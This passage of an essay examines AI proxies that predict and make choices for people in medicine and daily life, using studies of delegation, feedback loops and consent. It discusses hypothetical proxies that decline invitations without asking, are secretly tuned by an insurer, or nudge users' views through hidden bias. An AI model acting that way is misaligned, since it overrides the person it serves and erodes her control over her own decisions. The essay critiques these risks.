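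People seem less willing to delegate to an algorithm that copies their own preferences than to one that simply tries to do well. Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer, in *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, had people choose between lotteries and offered them an algorithm that would choose for them. Most were happy from the start to delegate to one that maximised expected value, meaning the average payout. Clearly fewer would delegate to one that tried to choose as they would, based on their previous choices, while avoiding plainly bad options. After a round that paid nothing, people became more likely to stop using the algorithm modelled on them, but not the other one. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices did not explain most of the difference.

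Suraci and colleagues give no figures in their short summary of the project, so the gap may be modest. But it bears on the ambiguity in "choose for me", because people were more willing to delegate to something that might improve on their choices than to something meant to reproduce them. One explanation is that people gain little from a copy of their own judgment except relief from choosing, and choosing between lotteries isn't much of a burden. Another is that people doubt a machine can know them. If the first explanation is right, a model of Ana would be more attractive to her than a model of a gambler is to the gambler.

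People might also trust a copy more if they decided what went into it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 people each chose whether an AI would predict their lottery choices from a description of their preferences that they had written or from a record of their past choices. They also guessed how often the AI would be right with each. Comparing their choices with their guesses could show whether people pick the option they expect to be more accurate or the one that lets them describe their preferences in their own words.

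In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people bargained with help from an AI that could advise them, coach them or negotiate in their place. Those who preferred the adviser said they wanted to stay in control, even though it meant more thinking. Those who preferred to delegate wanted to think less. The paper suggests that the loss of autonomy put people off full delegation despite its economic advantages. But it offers this explanation after the fact, and one of the people it quotes rejected the AI because "I don't trust AI bots". A better proxy may persuade people who distrust this one to delegate, but it won't persuade people who want control.

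Some activities are also worth doing for their own sake. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents in daily life and work, calls this the "experiential value of human involvement". Someone who enjoys cooking loses something if an agent plans every dinner, even if the dinners are excellent. Few patients enjoy choosing between operations, so this reason for keeping a choice probably matters less in a hospital. The survey also found that people who trusted AI more and preferred more automation were more likely to be willing to pay something for such agents, but the amount depended more consistently on how much money they expected to save or spend.

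In one survey, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked people about a shopping service much like a preference predictor. They imagined that an online bookseller knew their tastes well enough to send them books it predicted they would buy, and to charge their cards. Only a minority said they would sign up, and even fewer approved of the bookseller enrolling customers without asking. The respondents were answering for their present selves, though the scenario was hypothetical. Returning an unwanted novel is only a small nuisance, so fear of serious harm can't explain their reluctance. Many people like browsing for books, and they may not have wanted a company to do it for them.

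People might also resist a calculated choice because it seems less authentic, or less true to the person making it. In 2022 Kerem Oktar and Tania Lombrozo published five experiments on when people think someone should decide by intuition and when by careful analysis. Participants recommended intuition more for the kinds of decision in which they saw an intuitive choice as more authentic. When the researchers made authenticity more important in a decision, they changed how much of a role participants gave intuition and how far they endorsed advice from human experts and algorithms.

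The participants judged descriptions of decisions and had nothing at stake themselves. Their judgments help explain why the behavioural economist with the job offer yelled at her friend. But they show only what people associate with authenticity, and a gut feeling can be a poor guide to someone's deep commitments. Ana's gut feeling in the first weeks was to get everything over with, and she needed a fortnight of deliberation to settle on the operation that suited her better.

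### Predictions for a time without capacity

Bioethicists usually discuss preference predictors for patients who can't decide for themselves. In 2016 David Wendler and colleagues published a survey of more than a thousand hospital patients, who imagined that they had lost the capacity to make treatment decisions. The patients wanted treatment that matched their own preferences, but they also wanted their families involved and spared some of the burden. Most supported using a predictor to help.

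These patients' answers don't show that they would support Ana's plan, because they were comparing a predictor with relatives who would otherwise have to guess, while Ana would be comparing it with making the choice herself. Someone could consistently want a predictor if she were in a coma and refuse one while she was awake. The patients also saw the predictor as a help to their families, not a replacement for them, so their answers give little support to a binding proxy even for incapacitated patients.

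Doctors were warier. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024) surveyed 200 anaesthetists and 200 specialists in internal medicine in Germany about an imagined hospital program. It would predict the wishes of patients who could not express them, for use when there was no valid directive and their preferences were largely unknown. Asked to describe its risks in their own words, 146 doctors mentioned that decisions might become less human, 55 worried that colleagues would rely on it too much, and 46 feared wrong predictions. As benefits, 122 mentioned speed and 88 mentioned greater objectivity.

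The doctors were judging a tool for their work rather than a proxy for themselves, and nobody's treatment depended on their answers. Speed in particular benefits a busy ward more than it does the patient. Doctors who found ethically difficult situations stressful were slightly more favourable to the program, but the correlation was only 0.10, so hoping for relief from that stress explains very little of their attitude.

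Two of their comments also apply to competent patients. One doctor wrote that irrational decisions are sometimes legitimate too, and that a program would leave them out. Zhang and Ma found that language models tend to make people look more rational than they are, so a patient who is entitled to an odd choice may not get it from her model. Another doctor worried about discrimination against disabled people. Many healthy people can't imagine living with a serious disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life and would want full treatment. A model trained on what healthy people say about disability could repeat this mistake, and so could a healthy person who relies only on her own imagination.

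### Fifteen people train a proxy

Survey respondents give opinions on predictors they have never used, but Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, let people try one. In four workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained a prototype that was meant to speak for them if they lost capacity. All had some experience of serious illness, either their own or that of someone close to them, and six could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

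Each participant told the system which daily activities mattered to her, what she wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense she would accept for a longer life. She then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and decided in each whether she would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation. She saw the system's recommendation and its reasons only after deciding, and she could correct it before the next round. The software put her latest answers into the language model's next prompt without changing the model.

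Participants agreed with the system's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), which is also the figure NUS Medicine gives for its early prototype. But this counts what people said after reading the recommendation, and in nine of those cases the participant had first chosen the opposite. The recommendation matched people's original choices in only 56 cases (75%). Giving everyone the group's most common answer in each scenario would have matched 53, and with so few people, that difference means very little.

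The nine reversals can be read in more than one way. Sim and colleagues suggest that the system's reasoning helped people examine their own positions. One woman said it gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". But a fluent argument can also persuade someone to give up a preference, and one participant complained that the system was too agreeable and never challenged what he told it. A competent person can at least notice that she has changed her mind and reconsider. Once she has lost capacity, she can't object if the system gives her family an equally fluent argument.

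The participants wanted a lot of control over how the proxy worked. They asked for details of each illness, the suffering involved and the likely cost to their families. Several disliked having to answer yes or no, because their answer was "yes, on some conditions". They wanted to know who owned the system, whether the owner had a conflict of interest, and who else could see their records. One woman said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it. She trusted it because she had trained it, but she also wanted a person to witness the training. Some requests were impossible to meet, such as a forecast of how much pain they personally would feel.

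Participants were often willing to let the system handle conflict with other people. One preferred it to relatives who would want her kept alive no matter what, and to doctors who she believed were legally required to attempt resuscitation. Another hoped that if her family became emotional, it would uphold the wishes she had expressed with a clear mind. A widow wanted it to spare her children from feeling guilty. She chose resuscitation in most of the scenarios, although she knew it seldom works, because she wanted her children to know that someone had tried. A model that predicted her choice from her own comfort and survival would miss her concern for her children.

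Many of them nevertheless wanted a human to have the last word. One man agreed with the system in four of the five scenarios but still said a machine couldn't make such a painful decision. He objected to letting it decide, even though he was willing to accept its answers as his own.

All 15 participants were competent, but they were planning for a time when they would not be, and nobody was going to act on the prototype's recommendations. Their situation also differs from Ana's because a proxy that defends a person's wishes against her relatives is most useful when she can't do it herself, and Ana can tell her sister to stop interfering.

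### When people feel in control

The trial in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* studied competent people aged 18 to 28 who were facing real choices in the coming year, most often about education, careers or where to live. The simulated future selves gave no orders, and the participants kept the final choice, although the researchers recorded only their intentions.

Of the people who talked to two future selves, one for each option they were considering, 34.2% changed their preference, compared with 10.8% of the control group. People who met only one future self seemed to shift towards that self's option. After meeting a future self who had taken the first option, 18.4% moved to it, compared with 8.1% of the control group. For the second option, 15.4% moved, compared with 5.3%. Neither of these two effects was statistically significant at the usual threshold, so they are suggestive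 at best. The control group could move on as soon as they felt ready, while the others had to talk for at least seven minutes, so some of the difference may come from spending longer on the question.

The researchers also measured people's sense of agency, meaning how far they felt able to direct what happened to them. It changed no more among people who had met a future self than among those who had not. So the conversations changed what many participants wanted to do without making them feel less in charge. That may be fine, since people who change their minds after a useful conversation with a friend don't feel less in charge either, but people steered by a company towards its preferred option might report the same feeling.

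For this reason, attitudes are poor evidence about sovereignty, which depends on whether a person actually has the last say. Suppose an insurer secretly adjusts Bea's model to favour the cheaper operation. Bea may be delighted with the service and feel in control, but the insurer has taken over a decision that she gave to the model. Conversely, she may feel uneasy the night before surgery even though nobody has tampered with the model, she appointed it freely and the surgeon will stop if she says so. Her unease is a good reason to ask whether she still wants to go ahead, but it doesn't show that anyone has taken the decision from her.

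Attitudes are more informative about non-alienation, because a person's deep commitments can include a commitment to making her own decisions. If a woman has always refused to let others run her life, she may feel estranged from an operation that a proxy chose for her, even if it was the right one. The experiments with money can't identify such people, because someone might pay a few pence to choose between two gambles out of curiosity or habit. Freundt and colleagues found that these payments were unrelated to people's scores on standard questionnaires about autonomy and control, so neither measure is a reliable substitute for the other.

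A person's attitudes are most useful for finding out what she thinks she is agreeing to. If Ana says she wants the model because it will know better than she does, she may have misunderstood it, since it is built to copy her. If she wants it because she can't bear another week of thinking about surgery, she has understood what it can do for her, and her surgeon can ask whether a week's rest would help just as much.

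## Keeping a proxy answerable to a person who changes

If Ana keeps a predictor for years instead of using it once to pick an operation, it has to stay right about her as she changes, and using it may cause some of those changes. Suppose that Ana, who chose the smaller operation herself, keeps her predictor after the radiotherapy for lesser jobs, such as answering invitations, planning her weekends and booking her check-ups. Within five years it has made several thousand choices for her.

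### An old model of a new Ana

Most of the model's evidence about Ana comes from twenty years of diaries written before her diagnosis, in which she rushes through anything unpleasant. She learned to wait during the fortnight at her sister's house, and now waits overnight before making any decision that isn't urgent. But only a few months of entries show this change, so a model that gives every entry equal weight will keep making rushed decisions on her behalf.

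Dating the entries may not help much. Zhang and Ma found that language models usually recognised the information about time in their instructions but gave it little weight when predicting a particular person's answers. They think such models are easier to defend as approximations of a stable profile than as predictors of how someone changes.

Engineers also worry about the opposite problem, in which a simulated person drifts out of character during a long conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that repeating the full description of the person reduces the drift, but warns that a stable profile can still be inaccurate. A technique that keeps the model consistent with its description of Ana also keeps it simulating her as she was when someone wrote that description.

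Earp and colleagues count recency among the advantages of their predictor for incapacitated patients. An advance directive may be many years old, they point out, while developers could train a predictor on data from the patient's last weeks or months. For a competent user, recent data also has a drawback, because the last few weeks may have been unusual. If Ana is so tired after radiotherapy that she refuses every invitation, her refusals don't show whether she now prefers her own company or is waiting to feel better, and she may not know yet herself.

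Ana could tell her model what has changed, but such instructions can have too strong an effect. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested AI shopping agents and found that a stated preference, such as one for low prices, dominated their choices and largely suppressed everything else. A note saying that Ana now values rest might lead her model to cancel her morning swims.

People can also be wrong about what drives their preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people wanted AI help with emails that took more effort to write, but believed that urgency mattered most to them. If Ana corrects her model by describing herself, she may replace a true pattern with a false description. It is probably safer for her to point to particular choices she would now make differently.

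### A year of invitations

A loop could form in Ana's life in the following way. In the spring after her treatment, she is exhausted and turns down nearly everything. She lets the model answer her invitations. It predicts from her recent messages that she will want quiet evenings, and this is correct in April.

By September Ana has her strength back. An old friend invites her to a birthday dinner, and the model politely declines. Ana sees the reply that night and can't remember whether she would have wanted to go. She has seen many of these replies, and she tells her sister that she seems to have become someone who likes staying in. After five refusals in a row, the friend stops inviting her. Ana has many quiet evenings that autumn, and some are pleasant.

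In January the company retrains the model on the past year's records, which now include the refusals the model wrote and Ana's entries about the evenings that followed. The new version predicts quiet evenings more confidently and matches Ana's own answers more often than the old one did. When the company asks whether she wants to go to a dinner, she imagines a table of people she hasn't seen for a year and says no.

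The feedback loop involved the training data, Ana's friends and her picture of herself. If the company had left the model's own refusals out of the retraining, Ana would still have drawn her conclusion about staying in, and the friend would still have stopped asking. Freezing the model would have stopped the retraining, but a model frozen while Ana was exhausted in April would have become less accurate as she recovered.

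Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, describe similar loops in AI models of particular people's minds. In one of their invented cases, a clinic simulates a patient called Diego before it changes his treatment for depression. If the model predicts that he will disengage from therapy, his clinicians may speak to him more cautiously, he may trust them less, and he may then disengage. In another, a product that drafts emails for a designer called Maya predicts that she prefers conciliatory language. Its rewrites change how others perceive her and also supply the text it learns from next.

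*AI YOU Town* (2026) describes personal digital twins whose simulated interactions are meant to produce new evidence about the user, which updates her profile and improves later simulations. This can work only to the extent that the twin already behaves as she would, because if Ana's twin leaves a simulated party early, that is direct evidence only about the twin.

### Evidence for parts of the loop

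*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a prediction can change the choice it is about. Participants could take Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told some participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone. Their choice could not change what was already in the boxes, so taking both always paid $1 more. Even so, 41% to 45% took only Box B, compared with 15% to 26% when participants believed that a random device had filled it.

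There was no AI predictor. The participants changed how they reasoned because they believed something had forecast their choice. In a further study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the supposed AI had predicted. For some it always predicted Box B alone, and for the others it always predicted both boxes. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds as more of the participants' choices matched its predictions.

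Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but ordinary incentives explain part of the rise. When the AI always predicted both boxes, Box B was always empty, so people who took it alone got nothing and had a good reason to stop. Ana's loop depends partly on the same kind of incentive, since dinners are less inviting once her friends have drifted away. Human predictions can also have this effect. In a set of imagined scenarios, a human expert's predictions influenced people's choices somewhat more than an AI's did.

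Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, found that a personalised model can narrow a person's range even if it knows her tastes. They gave GPT-4o a profile of each of 1,000 Facebook users and had it choose repeatedly between two pages the user already followed. Its choices covered less varied topics than random picks from the same pairs. A generic model also reduced variety, but by less.

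In their second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts, and models chose on their behalf from the same catalogues. The personalised model's picks were more unusual than the participants' own and just as evenly spread across categories, but they were more alike. This similarity increased when the model picked one item at a time, as Ana's does with invitations, and when it worked from the person's earlier choices of the same kind. Matz and colleagues conclude that representing someone faithfully takes more than repeatedly choosing what is most typical of her. If Ana goes out one Friday in four, a model that predicts each Friday separately will keep her at home every week and be right 75% of the time.

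Using a system can also make people more likely to choose it again. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) assigned people to an AI or a human partner for emotional support. They were much more likely to pick the same kind of partner later, whatever they had originally wanted.

People may not notice that their views are shifting. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) discusses an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant biased for or against it. Afterwards, their opinions leaned towards the assistant's. Only 30% detected the bias when it contradicted their own view, and 10% when it agreed with it. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she can become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. Ana knows that she stays in more, but she doesn't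 know that the model contributed to the change.

Each of these experiments tested one part of a loop, mostly over one or a few sessions. None followed a person for months while a model of her was retrained on choices it had made for her. The account of Ana's year is therefore an extrapolation, though each step in it is fairly ordinary.

### Getting out of practice

In *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger objects that an AI that tells a person who she is and what she should do treats her identity as something to discover. Leuenberger argues, following Sartre and other existentialists, that people also create their identities through their choices and have to take responsibility for them. Someone who always relies on an AI to find her music, her career or her political candidate might eventually forget how to find them herself.

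She adds that arranging a person's life to fit their present tastes can "calcify" their identity. People often develop through things that don't suit them. Moving to a city that makes someone unhappy, for instance, might push them to take up a new hobby. A model that forecasts what Ana would choose will rarely send her to such a city, and a more accurate model will do so even less often.

Leuenberger thinks that following AI blindly is a moral failure, which is hard to accept unless one shares the existentialist view that people have a duty to create themselves. Ana may also do more to shape her life by swimming on a Saturday than by working out which day to see the dentist. But Leuenberger grants that her concerns matter most for the most substantial decisions, and her point about habit doesn't depend on people having that duty.

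Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, is more sympathetic to people who want help. People now face more decisions than they can handle well, he argues, and without AI they may lose control of their lives. With AI they risk "autocomplete for life", in which the priorities that guide them are no longer their own. He relies on Chang's view that people discover their values and reasons partly by making decisions. If AI is involved in enough of those decisions, it may shape the standards people use to judge their options, including the option of using less AI.

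Koralus mainly has in mind centrally controlled systems that nudge people towards whatever a planner thinks is good for them. Ana's model is supposed to follow her own preferences, so some of his argument doesn't apply to it, but his point about adaptation does. His example is employees who accepted whatever pension their employer provided. This worked well while employers commonly promised a share of final salary, but badly once people had to plan for themselves, and years of not having to think about pensions had probably left them less able to plan. A model could likewise serve Ana well for years and leave her out of practice when her sister falls ill and she has to weigh things that have never come up before.

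He would rather have AI that works like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure a student has considered the important questions but leaves her to answer them, and she may well end up disagreeing with him. Such a system could have asked Ana in September whether she was still tired. It would keep her in practice, but it would also give her back much of the work she wanted to be rid of, so it is more suitable for decisions she wants to make well than for those she would rather avoid.

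The evidence on lost skills mostly concerns work and study. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who said that the more they relied on AI, the less they knew about their customers and about how to do their tasks unaided. Auditors who had mostly worked with support software were worse at auditing tasks than others with similar experience. Students who had an AI's help in giving feedback on each other's work did worse once they lost that help. Buijsman and colleagues distinguish losing a skill from losing confidence in it, and either could make someone reluctant to overrule a machine.

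This doesn't establish that people get worse at choosing how to spend a weekend or which treatment to have. Others can check an audit against standards, but it isn't obvious what it would mean to be bad at choosing one's own weekend. Researchers could look for signs of decline, for example by testing whether heavy users of a proxy become less consistent when they repeat unaided choices, or come to regret those choices more.

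### What the company wants

Leuenberger compares trusting an AI with trusting a friend who says that you and his cousin Alex would be a perfect match. You would ask yourself whether he is sober, how well he knows you both, and whether he only wants someone to take his boring cousin out. You could also ask him what he thinks you and Alex have in common. It is much harder to find out what an AI's output is based on and what its developer intends.

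A company that charges Ana per decision earns more when she delegates more. One that takes payments from restaurants has a reason to send her to them. Any company that advertises its agreement rate also has an incentive to make its customers easier to predict, which was Sharadin's worry. Even if nobody intends to manipulate Ana, a team that tests two versions of the model and keeps the one that loses fewer subscribers may end up with the one that makes her less confident of managing alone.

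Koralus suggests asking whose agent an AI is. A health agency might put a gruesome warning on a fizzy drink, but hardly anyone would buy a personal assistant that showed them warnings they disliked. An assistant that does so anyway is probably serving someone else. He also points out that personalisation makes such influence harder to expose. When a shop raises its prices, its customers can compare what they paid, but if Ana's model slightly favours one restaurant and her sister's favours another, neither has much to complain about.

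Other organisations may want the model too. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine an insurer using Diego's clinical model to estimate whether he will stick to his treatment, and would restrict a model to the purposes the person has agreed to. Earp and colleagues note that developers can adapt openly available language models to run on local systems, so personal data need not go to anyone else. Koralus wants users to own and control the core of their systems. Local systems and user control would protect Ana's diaries and make secret changes to the model harder, but they would not stop the loop with the invitations, which needs no outside influence.

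### What it may do and what it may start

Bonagiri and colleagues separate two powers that people easily run together. Authority is what the model may do on a person's behalf, from making suggestions to spending her money. Autonomy is how much it may start without being asked. (They mean the system's autonomy here, not the person's.)

Bea's predictor had a great deal of authority, because it could decide which operation she had, but no autonomy, because it could do so only after she asked. A model that interrupts Ana every evening with ideas for the weekend has plenty of autonomy but almost no authority. Bonagiri and colleagues call a system with a lot of both a strong proxy agent. Their example is Maya's product, which can begin and finish work in her name.

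The distinction shows where Ana's arrangement went wrong. Declining a dinner takes little authority, and she had willingly given it. But the model also decided that each invitation was one it should answer, so Ana never got to consider whether she wanted to go. With the same authority, it could have shown her each invitation and waited for her to say "you decide". That would have taken her a little more effort, but she would have known in September that her friends were still inviting her.

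An advisory model can also influence decisions it has no authority to make. Diego's model can't change his treatment, but his therapist might start to treat his disagreement as a symptom that the model predicted. Limits on what a system can do by itself would not prevent this.

Some conditions concern whether to have such a model in the first place. In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a principle for what they call digital duplicates, which are partial AI recreations of real people that can act without constant control. They argue that it is permissible to create and use one when five conditions hold:

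- the person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
- it does at least some good;
- the people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate;
- someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks;
- the situation doesn't call for the real person to be present.

Ana's friend didn't know that software was turning her down, and might have telephoned if she had. The last condition rules out some jobs however well the model does them, such as keeping Ana's sister company in hospital. Danaher and Nyholm expect the risk condition to be the hardest to satisfy, because digital copies spread easily and are hard to destroy. They present the five conditions as enough to make using a duplicate permissible, not as a test of whether it is a good idea. Tech Policy Press' *digital twins demand a new social contract* argues that ethical conditions are not enough without enforceable legal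 rights and control over the data.

Of the five conditions, only consent to continuing use directly concerns a person who changes. Ana could meet all five in April, and the predictor could still represent her badly by September if her preferences have changed.

### Handing back the uncertain decisions

A company could have the model decide only when it is confident and return the other decisions to Ana. Suppose that she faces 100 decisions, and that the model would match her on 80 of them. Its results depend on how confident it is:

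| | Decisions | Matches | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model confident | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Model unsure | 40 | 23 | 17 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 20 |

If the model decides everything, Ana gets 20 choices that she would not have made. If it returns the 40 uncertain decisions to her, she gets only three, but she has to make those 40 decisions herself, including 23 that the model would have got right.

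Whether this is worth it depends on the stakes, as it did with the operation. The model mismatches her on 5% of the confident decisions, so she should delegate those unless a mismatch would harm her more than 20 times as much as not having to choose would benefit her. It mismatches her on 42.5% of the uncertain ones, which lowers the limit to about 2.4 times. The company's rule is right for decisions between those limits. She might as well delegate all 100 if the stakes are lower, and she should delegate none if they are higher.

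The rule needs confidence scores that match how often the model is right, and Buijsman and colleagues note that AI systems can be wildly wrong with high confidence. The scores can also go out of date. If Ana changes and the model doesn't, it might stay confident on the same 60 decisions but be right on only 45. She would then get 15 unwanted choices, and she couldn't tell from the scores. In the invitation loop, the model became more confident as it drew her further from what she used to enjoy.

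Even perfect scores would only identify the decisions that are easy to predict, which are often the ones a person most wants to make herself. Anyone who knows Ana could predict that she would take her sister in after an operation, but Ana would still want to make the offer herself. Many of the 40 uncertain decisions may not matter to her. For example, the model can't predict which of two films she will pick because she would be equally happy with either. A company that followed the rule could ask Ana which film she wants, but invite her sister to stay without asking her.

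### Reserved decisions and time to object

Ana therefore needs a list of decisions that the model must return to her however confident it is. The list might include anything about her sister, any medical treatment, and ending a friendship. If it covers ten of the 60 decisions the model is confident about, the model makes 50 decisions and Ana makes 50. She has more decisions to make, but they are no longer only the ones the model is unsure about.

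A list made in advance will miss some decisions, because a matter can become important without seeming so. Declining six dinners with the same friend may end the friendship, even if each refusal seems trivial. So the list should also cover patterns. For example, the proxy could return the decision to the person it represents before refusing anyone a third time. Buijsman and colleagues also recommend warnings when a case is unlike a system's training data. For Ana, the first weekend after her sister falls ill would be such a case.

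For the rest, the model could announce each choice and wait before acting on it. The wait should depend mainly on how hard the choice is to undo. A couple of hours might be enough for a dinner, while selling a flat should wait weeks. The company shouldn't count Ana's silence as agreement when it retrains the model.

Vetoes work poorly if the person has to check everything, because people are bad at watching for rare mistakes. Buijsman and colleagues report that drivers react more slowly the more they trust a self-driving system, and that in one study consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote their first drafts. They describe a better arrangement in breast cancer screening, where a radiologist and an AI examine the images independently and either can refer the woman for further tests. This keeps the radiologist in practice, because she still does the whole job.

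Ana could borrow this idea by deciding one invitation in ten before she sees what the model would do. This would keep her in practice, give the company some answers that the model didn't write, and let her regularly check how well the model still matches her. With only ten such answers a month, though, one poor month could easily be chance. Her experience with the model would still influence her unaided answers somewhat, but they are the best evidence available.

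When the model does choose, it should give reasons that she can check. "You prefer quiet evenings" doesn't help her if she has come to believe it. If the reason had been "You wrote on 14 April that you were too tired to see anyone", she could have answered in September that this was no longer true. Buijsman and colleagues report that popular techniques for explaining AI outputs don't help people spot wrong outputs. A dated message is easier to judge, provided that the software retrieves the original rather than composing it.

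### Renewing consent and updating directives

Bonagiri and colleagues want separate permissions for collecting a person's data, modelling her, simulating her, acting for her and sharing the results. They also want her to be able to narrow or withdraw these permissions, and to retire an outdated model by saying that it no longer represents her, without having to prove that it is wrong.

Ana will withdraw her permissions only if she notices a problem, and she noticed nothing in the loop with the invitations. Her permissions should therefore expire on a fixed date unless she renews them, though the company would prefer them to continue until she cancels. She should also renew them after any large change in her life, such as an illness, a bereavement or a new relationship.

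The experiment on emotional support suggests that a person who has used a proxy for a year may want to renew it mainly because she is used to it. Spending a month without the model before each renewal would help a little. Ana would answer her own invitations, see whom she missed, and find out whether choosing is still as tiresome as she remembers. Then she could have the company build a new model from a fresh interview instead of renewing the old one. The interview study described earlier got most of its accuracy from two hours of conversation, so starting again need not be much work.

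Advance directives also go out of date. Updating them could be much easier if a predictor drafted the directive and Ana edited it. Each year the model could produce a new draft, mark what differs from the signed version, and show which records led to each change. Ana might see that the new draft adds a refusal of a feeding tube because of an entry she wrote the week her father died, and strike out the change.

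A fluent draft is easy to approve, and in the Singapore workshops several people changed their answers after reading the system's recommendations. Ana should therefore answer the most important questions herself before she sees the draft. The model should also leave a question blank when it has little evidence, so that she isn't correcting a guess. Easier drafting would not solve every problem with directives. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning care in advance affects treatment decisions at the end of life, and they take this as a reason to try something new. But a well-drafted directive still doesn't help if the hospital can't find it or doesn't follow it.

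Ana might lose capacity four years after she last edited her directive, and the latest version of the model might then predict a choice that conflicts with what she signed. The prediction draws on newer evidence, but she never approved it, and some of that evidence may come from choices the model made for her. The signed directive should prevail on the questions it answers, unless it allows the model to update her instructions. If it does, she should also have specified how much the model may change them, and for how long after her last edit.
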